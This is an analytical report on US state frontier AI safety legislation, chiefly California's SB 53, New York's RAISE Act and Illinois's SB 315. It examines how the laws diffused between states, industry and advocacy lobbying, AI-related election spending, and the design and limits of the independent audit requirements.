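Research on other policies would have predicted less copying in New York. *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2020) examined 18 policies that spread among the states between 1983 and 2014. It found that states rewrote complex policies more than simple ones, and that well-resourced legislatures rewrote more on average. An earlier study of 12 policies, Hansen, Jansa and Gray's *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, found that legislatures with less money for staff copied more text from earlier adopters.

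SB 53 is complex and New York's legislature is well resourced, so both findings suggest that New York would rewrite the bill heavily. Its legislators did roughly that in June 2025, when they passed their own text. The governor's office did the copying later, which studies of legislative capacity are less suited to explaining.

The frontier laws are also unusual in that they come from California, New York and Illinois, which all have Democratic governors. Linder and colleagues found that Republican legislators' bills resembled each other across states more than Democrats' bills did. That finding is an average over many subjects, however, so it is weak evidence about a field with one obvious template.

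### Learning, competition and imitation

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others **policy diffusion**. They usually distinguish three ways it can happen without pressure from a higher level of government:

- In **learning**, officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if the results were good.
- In **competition**, they respond to the economic effects of a neighbor's policy, for instance by keeping taxes or rules light enough that businesses do not leave.
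- In **imitation**, they adopt a policy because of who adopted it before, with little regard to its results.

Shipan and Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), which studied antismoking rules in 675 American cities, found evidence that policies spread through learning, economic competition, imitation and pressure from state governments. Imitation had the shortest-lived effect, and larger cities imitated less.

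New York could not have learned from SB 53's results, because the law had not yet taken effect when Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Hochul could learn only about its politics, such as whether a governor could sign a frontier AI law without strong industry opposition. Illinois's governor signed his state's law six months after SB 53 took effect, which is very little time to judge a statute meant to prevent rare disasters.

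Even with more time, legislators will find it difficult to learn from SB 53. If no catastrophe happens in California, nobody will know whether the law prevented one. Legislators can still learn from smaller things, such as how many incidents companies report, how detailed their frameworks are, and how much compliance costs.

Competition between states probably played some part, since Newsom worried about California's competitiveness and New York's technology companies wanted rules like California's. But the usual threat that companies will move to avoid strict laws is weak here, because a frontier developer can't escape New York's law by moving its headquarters to Texas if it keeps offering its model in New York. Officials may still fear losing offices and jobs, because a strict law could make their state look unfriendly to the industry.

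Imitation better explains parts of New York's text, such as the copied finding about wildfires and the cross-reference that no longer points to the right section. Drafters who had weighed each clause would probably have changed both. But these leftovers show only that someone worked quickly from California's text, not why Hochul chose it.

Her main stated reason, a common benchmark for the leading technology states, doesn't quite match any of the three. It might be called coordination, since matching another state's law has some benefit even if the text is mediocre. States that copy for this reason would copy definitions and core duties closely and feel freer to change penalties and reporting offices, which is largely what New York did.

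States may not be copying from one another at all. An LSE article (2015) describes a study of two policy issues in which legislators tended to start from interest groups' model bills rather than other states' experiments. More recently, *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed guidance on AI in schools from the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico. This guidance is not binding, so copying it carries less risk than copying a bill.

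Of the 36 documents, 21 cited another state's work, mostly that of a few early publishers such as Oregon, North Carolina and Washington. Only 8 of the 61 citations marked a borrowing, and the rest pointed readers to the other state's material. TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, was the more important source. Wyoming used its template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

Memon and colleagues found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases in the 36 documents, which total 1,539 pages. These phrases overlap, so a single copied 100-word passage contains 91 of them.

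California is a large state and published its AI guidance for schools in September 2023, a month after Oregon and before most other states, but only four states cited it. SB 53's influence may therefore come less from California's general prestige than from the lack of any rival law and the number of AI companies already subject to California's rules.

Copying can also make a policy less effective. Joshua Jansa, one of the researchers behind the studies of text borrowing, told Route Fifty (2022) that heavier copying was associated with about a 12 percent reduction in success. He measured the results of laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation using health surveys and donor registrations. Having the policy still brought most of the benefit. States that copy a lot may have less money to carry out their laws, so copying may not have caused the whole difference. Frontier AI laws have no comparable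 measure of success.

### Why three enacted laws are not enough

The similarity of the California, New York and Illinois laws is weak evidence that one state's frontier law leads to another's. Only New York and Illinois count as cases, because California had no enacted frontier law to follow. Those two states also have a lot in common besides having California's SB 53 as a precedent. Both are wealthy, have Democratic governors and well-staffed legislatures, and acted after Congress had failed to pass its own law. Any of these factors could explain the two laws about as well as California's example does.

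New York and Illinois aren't independent cases either. Illinois's drafters could borrow from New York as well as California, so the Illinois law partly reflects New York's decision. If Governor Hochul had vetoed the RAISE Act, Illinois might have passed a different law or none.

The count of three depends on how one defines a frontier law. In 2026, Connecticut adopted SB 5, a broader AI bill that also regulates frontier developers, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that represents start-ups. Including SB 5 would give three later cases instead of two, still far too few to separate the effect of precedent from other influences.

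Most state AI bills fail, so a larger sample of enacted laws would still be a selected group. Curl and Rozenshtein count almost 150 enacted AI bills out of the more than 1,200 from 2025, or about one in eight. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, analyzed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that most never reached a floor vote. Whether a bill went to a specialist committee mattered most for reaching a vote, and support from both parties mattered most for becoming law.

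Suppose ten states each introduce a frontier AI bill after California's SB 53. Four copy its text and six write their own. Two of the copies become law, and the other eight bills fail.

| | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of SB 53 | 4 | 2 |
| Original texts | 6 | 0 |

Every enacted law follows California's SB 53, but most drafters did not copy it, and half of those who did failed to get their bills enacted. Looking only at enacted laws therefore overstates SB 53's influence on state bills. If twenty more states had introduced copies and all had failed, the enacted laws would be the same, even though copying SB 53 would have been a much less successful way to get a law passed.

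Two of the four copies passed and none of the six original texts did, but even the full table would not show that copying helps a bill pass. The copies may have been in states where a frontier bill had a better chance anyway. In Kim's data, bills were significantly more likely to pass if their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Sponsors with that alignment might also be more likely to copy a text that another Democratic governor had signed.

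New York shows how a governor can add to the problem. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 differed sharply from California's later SB 53. If Governor Hochul had vetoed it, any study of enacted laws would have left it out. She negotiated changes instead, and the enacted version was much closer to SB 53. Either way, the enacted laws would have been better evidence of what governors would sign than of what New York's legislators had wanted.

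A fair test of SB 53's influence would start with every frontier bill introduced since September 2025, including those that died in committee. It would compare the bills' wording separately from the duties they impose, date each version, and compare the states that introduced bills with similar states that didn't. It would still miss some influence, because a legislator may decide that California's law already makes the large developers publish their safety frameworks and so never file a bill.

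## Sponsors, supporters and opponents

Advocacy groups helped write California's SB 53, Anthropic gave technical advice, and trade associations pressed for cuts to the bill.

### Who takes part

The legislator who files a bill and steers it through committees is called its sponsor in most states and its author in California. The author negotiates amendments and can withdraw the bill if they change it too much. Co-authors add their names to show support, though they may have written none of the text. In New York, a bill usually has a lead sponsor in each chamber, as the RAISE Act did with Gounardes and Bores.

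In California, "sponsor" usually means an outside organization that formally backs a bill and may have proposed the idea, drafted text or recruited witnesses. Economic Security California Action cosponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, so the second campaign could draw on experience from the first.

A company can help with a bill without endorsing it, and legislators also consult opponents. Senator Wiener's spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had given technical help on SB 53 and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group that wanted the bill changed.

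Any group can register a position by writing to the committee that is hearing a bill. A group that registers as "oppose unless amended" might drop its opposition and become neutral if legislators make particular changes. Totals of supporters and opponents reflect how well each side organized, but not how much influence it had, because a start-up with five employees counts as much as Google.

### How they change a bill

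A committee chair can demand amendments before letting a bill through. These amendments sometimes make the bill stricter, as when the privacy committee chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan added audits to SB 53 in July 2025.

A legislator who refuses to give up a provision may have to drop the whole bill. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* describes two cases from 2024. Bauer-Kahan withdrew her bill on AI discrimination after the Senate drastically scaled it back. Assembly Member Josh Lowenthal shelved a bill to fine social media companies for harming children after a spending committee lowered the fines and made them harder to impose. The committee's amendments closely followed Meta's recommendations. In August 2025, Wiener instead continued with SB 53 after the Assembly's spending committee removed its audit requirement.

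Companies can also offer support in return for amendments. In 2024, after Wiener amended SB 1047 in response to industry feedback, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill despite this cautious endorsement.

None of the main trade groups that opposed SB 53 publicly moved to a neutral position. Among the big developers, Google came closest to neutrality. It had opposed SB 1047 but took no public position on SB 53. Its silence may mean little, because a trade association can oppose a bill on its members' behalf.

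### The coalitions for and against SB 1047 and SB 53

Much of the technology industry fought SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition. Pluribus News put the number at more than 150 "entities and individuals," more than three times the number of supporters. Opponents included Google, OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "set a precedent for other states."

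Wiener's amendments did not satisfy the trade groups. R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill* lists Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among the organizations that urged Newsom to veto the amended bill. Several prominent Democrats from the San Francisco Bay Area also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Another, Representative Zoe Lofgren, personally lobbied state lawmakers.

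The supporters were more varied. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* describes a coalition of activists, scientists, AI workers, actors and unions. A few smaller technology companies, such as Imbue and Notion, also backed the bill, and Elon Musk gave it a lukewarm endorsement. A post by supporters, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, reported that more than 4,000 people had called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign. That figure comes from the campaign itself, but it suggests that the 3-to-1 ratio among registered groups poorly reflected public opinion.

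AI researchers also disagreed about SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, supported it, while Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. After the veto, Newsom appointed Li to his expert group.

SB 53 met much less resistance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opposed outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless the bill was amended. Such a summary names only the leading groups, so these five opponents are not comparable with the count of 165.

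| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks |
| Google | Opposed | No public position |
| Meta | Opposed | Launched a super PAC (a fund for unlimited election spending) to resist regulation |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |

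Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, writing that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington." Civil society groups, unions and AI safety organizations also supported the bill. Several focus on young people, and Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) compared the bill to protections that lawmakers failed to adopt when social media was new.

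Opposition to SB 53 was weaker partly because the bill affects few companies. The San Francisco Public Press found that only five in the Bay Area met both of the bill's thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Start-ups and their investors, who had helped make the campaign against SB 1047 so large, had less to fear from SB 53.

### Which provisions companies resist most

Companies seem to fight hardest against provisions that could make them pay for a disaster or stop them from releasing a model. SB 1047 contained both. After Wiener left them out of SB 53, Anthropic's support became firmer and Google went quiet. But he also changed much else in the bill, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of either provision.

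Penalties and outside checks also provoke strong resistance, as the cuts to SB 53 showed. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes Transformer as reporting that industry opposition also led to the removal of the RAISE Act's audits.

Large developers find it easier to accept publishing a safety framework because they had already promised something similar, but they care about how much they must reveal. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that disclosing nothing would be better than having to explain redactions. SB 53 still requires developers to explain redactions, but unlike SB 1047, it doesn't let the state see the redacted text.

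### The Illinois liability bill

In February 2026 Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the worst disasters. OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it.

The text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covered "critical harms," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, without meaningful human intervention. A developer would not be liable if it had:

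- published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- published a transparency report when it released the model
- not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly"

The last condition would have protected companies that were merely careless. If a developer overlooked a flaw that a reasonably careful competitor would have caught, and a terrorist exploited it to kill 200 people, the victims' families might have a negligence claim under ordinary law. SB 3444 would have blocked that claim if the developer had completed the required paperwork. Drexel University law professor Anat Lior said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically doesn't consider the state of mind of whoever caused the harm (quoted in Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

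The shield also had a perverse threshold, which would have made the developer safer from lawsuits after a larger disaster than after a smaller one. If the same attack had killed 90 people and injured nobody else, it would not have counted as a critical harm, and the families could have sued as usual.

Qualifying for the shield would have been easy for a large developer. A developer with a similar protocol could have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counted, so a company that already followed SB 53 might have gained the protection without doing anything new. OpenAI had asked Newsom for the same kind of equivalence in 2025, but the resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI wrote the Illinois text.

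OpenAI changed course in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. She said OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to harmonized safety standards. She also said "we were silent" on the shield and that some people had taken this as an endorsement. This explanation is hard to accept because the shield was the point of the bill. Developers had to publish protocols and reports only if they wanted the protection.

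Cunningham chaired the subcommittee that heard the AI bills, according to Cutinello's *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, but SB 3444 still stalled. The action log in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows four successive committee deadlines and no vote. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, which assigns bills to committees.

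### Does company support prove that a bill is weak?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last round of cuts to the bill. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office said the bill would establish "a level playing field." A company that already kept its voluntary safety commitments had something to gain from a law that required its competitors to do the same.

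But companies have also supported demanding bills. Anthropic leaned toward supporting SB 1047 although the bill still included a release ban and damages. In April 2026 it backed SB 3261, an Illinois bill that at that stage would have made developers liable if their models seriously harmed children. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed its successor, SB 315, which requires outside audits. Crowell & Moring quotes OpenAI calling SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws."

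A company's support for a bill shows only that it prefers the bill to what it expects to happen without it. By May 2026, OpenAI already had to prepare for similar laws in California and New York, so a third would add less of a burden. It had also just faced a backlash over SB 3444. The company might have opposed the same bill two years earlier.

Arguably, company support also helps stricter clauses pass. Opponents often tell legislators that a requirement is unworkable, which is harder to believe when a company that would have to comply says it can. The support also divides the industry and makes it politically safer for a hesitant governor to sign.

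California offers little evidence that company support strengthens bills. The legislature did not amend SB 53 after Anthropic endorsed it, so the endorsement cannot have added anything to the text, though it may have discouraged further cuts or made Newsom more willing to sign. Illinois is a better example, since its legislature passed an audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. But The X Radio reported that Illinois lawmakers had clarified the audit rules to address concerns from Anthropic, among others, and had delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Company support may have helped the requirement survive, and these concessions may have helped win that support.

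Dated drafts and records of private lobbying would be the most useful evidence for deciding between the two explanations. If companies tend to endorse bills only after sponsors remove the hardest clauses, their support is a sign that the bill is weak. The explanation that company support splits the opposition would be stronger if a company endorsed a bill with a strict clause and undecided legislators then backed the bill, citing that company. It would also help to know what the company was already doing voluntarily, because a clause that looks strict can require nothing new.

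### Party and partisanship

Frontier AI safety does not yet divide the parties neatly. Democratic governors signed all three enacted laws, but SB 1047's best-known political opponents were also Democrats. In Michigan, Republican Representative Sarah Lightner introduced a frontier bill, HB 4668, in 2025. Republicans joined the California Senate's unanimous vote for the early version of SB 53, and Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 partly to satisfy Republican senators.

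In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied why early state AI policy was often bipartisan and what made it less so. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. They also examined the hearings and votes behind AI rules enacted in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

Respondents from both parties agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. Sixty-five percent wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference by party. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8 percent wanted the industry to regulate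 itself.

The case studies followed a similar pattern:

- **Idaho, 2019.** A Republican's bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free from bias. After he narrowed it to transparency, the legislature passed it unanimously. The bail industry, whose business the software threatened, helped to draft it.
- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021.** Both parties supported a rule that employers must tell applicants when AI analyzes their video interviews. Some Republicans voted against a later requirement to report applicants' race.
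- **Colorado, 2021.** A bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set civil rights and consumer groups against insurers, and passed on a party-line vote.
- **Colorado, 2022.** Limits on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics supported the bill, and only two industry witnesses testified against it.

Jacobson and colleagues identified four things that can trigger partisanship: how sponsors define the problem, what remedy they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area they attach the issue to. They also warned that agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus," in which Republicans accept the rules because they require little, while Democrats see them as a first step.

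The theory fits SB 53 fairly well. Catastrophic AI risk is a new problem associated with neither party, and publishing safety plans is a light remedy. The theory would predict more conflict over audits, release bans or a new regulator.

However, the study is weak evidence about frontier bills. Only about 2 percent of the legislators responded, none of them from California, and Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all legislators. The survey also predates ChatGPT. All four case studies concern rules that passed, so they cannot show how often partisanship stops a bill.

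### Election spending

After the fight over SB 1047, AI companies and investors began spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 while SB 53 was before the Assembly. It favors light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

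A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not go toward elections.

Dayen reported in the American Prospect that American Innovators, a group aligned with Andreessen Horowitz, had texted New Yorkers to urge them to oppose the RAISE Act. He also reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC had held fundraisers for Governor Hochul in the weeks before she proposed her rewrite. But supporters of the bill had held a fundraiser for her too, so the donations alone can't explain her decision.

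#### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. A super PAC in the Leading the Future network released its first attack ad against him in December 2025, while Hochul was still negotiating over his bill. The network spent about $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary.

Safety-minded groups spent even more to help Bores. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a total of $19 million for all such groups. Bores still lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher led 39 percent to 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

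The attack ads probably did not decide the race. Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future by roughly two to one. Lasher was already the favorite, with $10 million in support from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. He promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores, so the industry gained little in policy from his victory.

The campaign may have been aimed more at other politicians than at Manhattan's voters. Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians." By his account, Leading the Future wanted to show that legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input will become targets, while Public First wanted to show that those legislators can count on support. In his concession speech, quoted in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Bores similarly said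 that powerful people had "wanted to make me an example."

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's law 13 days after Bores lost, so if the aim was to frighten state officials, it did not work on him. Some legislators elsewhere may have been more cautious. Public First's money could also have reassured them, though the candidate it had spent the most on had just lost.

#### The November elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to the tracker Stan cites. They became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

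Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, its largest outlay on a competitive general election, but Graham lost. Public First had mixed results. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that Public First spent $600,000 against Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in his Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost the general election.

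These results are weak evidence of how voters judge AI safety laws, because many other issues decided the races. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

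## The independent audit requirement from California to Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Its drafters started from two enacted laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and neither requires these audits. The audit requirement is therefore a hard test of political precedent, because legislators who only copied other states' enacted laws would not have included it. Legislators in all three states had proposed audits since 2024, but no state had enacted them.

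### Audit clauses in earlier bills

California's *SB 1047* would have required each developer it covered to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's main duties, including the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A state agency would have written the rules for these audits. Developers would have had to publish a redacted audit report and give the attorney general the full version on request. The attorney general could also have sought penalties from auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

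In March 2025, Illinois state representative Daniel Didech proposed a narrower version of the requirement in *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025). Once a year, an auditor would have checked whether a large developer was following its own safety protocol. The auditor would also have listed any passages too unclear to check, and any suspected false statements or improper redactions. The developer would have published the report within 90 days, with redactions, and the attorney general could have inspected the unredacted version. The proposal did not become law, but Didech later sponsored SB 315 in the House.

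SB 53 had no audit clause until July 16, 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added one. The clause applied to developers with more than $100 million in revenue and covered only their compliance with their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030. Committee staff explained that the young AI auditing industry needed time to grow.

The staff gave two reasons for adding audits. Newsom's expert group had called for third-party assessment, and New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, which the staff described as requiring audits. The first reason only loosely supports the requirement, because the passages the staff quoted are mainly about outsiders testing models for risks, and a compliance audit does not require the auditor to test anything.

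The Assembly's spending committee deleted the clause on August 29, and SB 53 became law without an audit requirement.

### Did New York ever pass an audit requirement?

The California staff were wrong about New York, and other writers have made the same mistake. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the duties in the bill legislators had approved. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reported that New York had passed an audit requirement and then dropped it during months of negotiations.

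Legislators dropped the audits from the RAISE Act before they voted in June 2025, so Governor Hochul had no audit clause to negotiate away. New York gives each amended version of a bill a new letter. The California staff's footnote links to version A of the Assembly bill, but the legislature passed version B, the one named in Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Gluck's comparison of the RAISE Act with SB 53 also uses version B, and it lists no audit among a developer's duties. The California staff credited the bill with whistleblower protections too, which legislators had removed by the time of the vote.

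The signed act has no audit requirement either. It requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but not to hire an auditor. Some accounts say that one audit requirement survived, possibly because of this disclosure rule.

The best evidence that the RAISE Act does not require an independent audit is a later bill from Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act. In May 2026 he introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) to add yearly outside verification, which he would hardly have needed to do if the act already required an audit. The bill also reprints the act's existing list of violations that can lead to a fine, and none of them concerns an audit.

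Writers often confuse the versions of the RAISE Act. For example, Levi and colleagues compare the Illinois law with New York's and say that New York's has a threshold of 100 casualties and a computing-cost test. Both provisions come from the June text, which the March 2026 amendments replaced.

The confusion may have also affected California's bill. The privacy committee's staff cited the RAISE Act's passage as a sign that audits might be important, so the committee added audits partly because of a New York precedent that did not exist.

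### What SB 315 requires

Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines parts of the California and New York laws. Its definitions and its ten subjects for a safety framework match California's. It also keeps California's looser wording, under which a developer describes how it "approaches" each subject, rather than New York's, under which a developer must describe in detail how it "handles" them. The whistleblower rules follow California's too. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations and the yearly ownership filings match New York's.

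Only the attorney general can sue a developer for violating the act. After a hearing, the state's emergency management agency can separately impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that fails to file its ownership statement.

The act bars local governments from regulating frontier models, which goes further than California's law. The bar covers only frontier models, so it would not stop Chicago from regulating hiring software, for example. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary describes it more broadly, as reserving AI regulation in general to the state.

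The audit clause applies to large frontier developers from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Each year, the auditor must check whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. One of those rules requires the company to follow its own framework, so the audit also covers the promises the company makes there. It does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the act. The auditor examines the company's compliance and doesn't have to test a model, although Morrison Foerster describes the requirement as "safety audits of frontier AI models."

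The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and can see unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read these documents on its premises and restrict note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. A developer that skips the audit faces the act's usual civil penalties.

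The act gives Illinois officials no explicit right to see the full audit report, yet it exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests. An earlier draft may have given officials more access, or the drafters may have expected the attorney general to obtain reports through lawsuits.

The act also lets Illinois accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own, but only if the federal standard includes comparable audits. California and New York set no such condition.

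Every bill in the table except the RAISE Act called for yearly audits.

| Bill | Who needs an audit | Starting date | What the auditor checks | What the state can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | January 1, 2026 | The bill's safety duties, including reasonable care | Full report on request |
| Illinois HB 3506, as proposed in March 2025 | Developers spending at least $100 million a year on computing power for training | No delay specified | Mainly the developer's own protocol | Full report on request |
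| California SB 53, July and August 2025 | Developers with revenue over $100 million | 2030 | The developer's own protocol | Summary |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed and as signed | Nobody | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted in 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | January 1, 2028 | The act's framework and publication rules | Redacted report |
| New York S. 10373, proposed in May 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Early 2027 | Mainly the developer's own framework | Full report on request |

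Version A of the RAISE Act, which is not in the table, required large developers to undergo independent audits of their compliance with the bill, as SB 1047 had.

### How SB 315 passed

On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed new text to replace that of a dormant 2025 bill titled "BUSINESS-TECH." The session was due to close on May 31, and using a bill that had already passed a committee saved time. Both chambers passed the new text within 16 days of its filing, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

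The audit clause drew criticism at the first hearing, on May 13. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing in the clause "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor." The committee still backed the text 13 to 0.

Over the next week, the sponsors amended the bill in response to requests and recommendations from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments specified who could serve as an auditor, what the report had to contain and how companies could protect confidential material. They also moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028, added the ownership filings and fees, and made clear that the act created no civil liability. No public breakdown shows which group asked for which change, although the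 rules on auditors' qualifications plainly address Curran's complaint.

At the second hearing, on May 20, Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet said little had been resolved. She argued that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The committee again voted 13 to 0.

The Senate adopted four amendments on May 21 and passed the bill 52 to 5 the same day. The House passed it unchanged on May 27, 110 to 0. Curran and Senator Bill Cunningham, whose own bill to shield developers from liability had stalled, became chief co-sponsors that day. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 and called Illinois a "national leader in setting guardrails," according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

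SB 315 had much less time than SB 53, yet Illinois legislators used part of it to make the audit clause more precise. This counts somewhat against the view that short windows weaken bills. But legislators also delayed the audit requirement by a year, so they did make some concessions to industry in the final days.

### Can audits work without agreed standards?

Opponents argued that the requirement came too early. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress objected that there were no certified AI safety auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) added that auditors could not measure vague terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight."

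NetChoice's examples are weak. The act's definitions and duties never use the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk." They do use "meaningful human oversight" without defining it, but so do the California and New York laws.

TechNet's broader complaint is more serious. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." In financial auditing, that phrase refers to detailed professional rules. AI safety auditors have no comparable rules, and the act does not assign any agency to write them. Competent auditors might therefore disagree about how much evidence they need to conclude that a company has substantially complied.

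The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the audit is modest enough to work anyway. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe or whether its safeguards are good enough. For example, a framework might promise that the company will test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and that a named executive will approve the results before release. An auditor can look for the test records and the approval without knowing how dangerous the model is.

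This answers most of TechNet's objection, but it also means the audit may reveal little. The company could keep every promise while using poor tests, or it could avoid making promises that an auditor can check. The center quotes one framework's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input," which a company can hardly violate. Audits could even encourage such wording, since auditors can more easily catch a company breaking specific promises.

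Didech's 2025 proposal partly dealt with this problem by requiring the auditor to list passages that were too unclear to check, and Gounardes's New York bill does the same. Auditors under SB 315 must describe deviations and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but they have no explicit duty to report that a framework is too vague.

The center also argued that the delay gives auditors time to develop their methods and that the law will create demand for their services. This is plausible, but the demand will be small because few companies meet the act's thresholds. An auditor with so few possible clients may hesitate to criticize one of them. The ban on payments tied to results doesn't remove this pressure, because the developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

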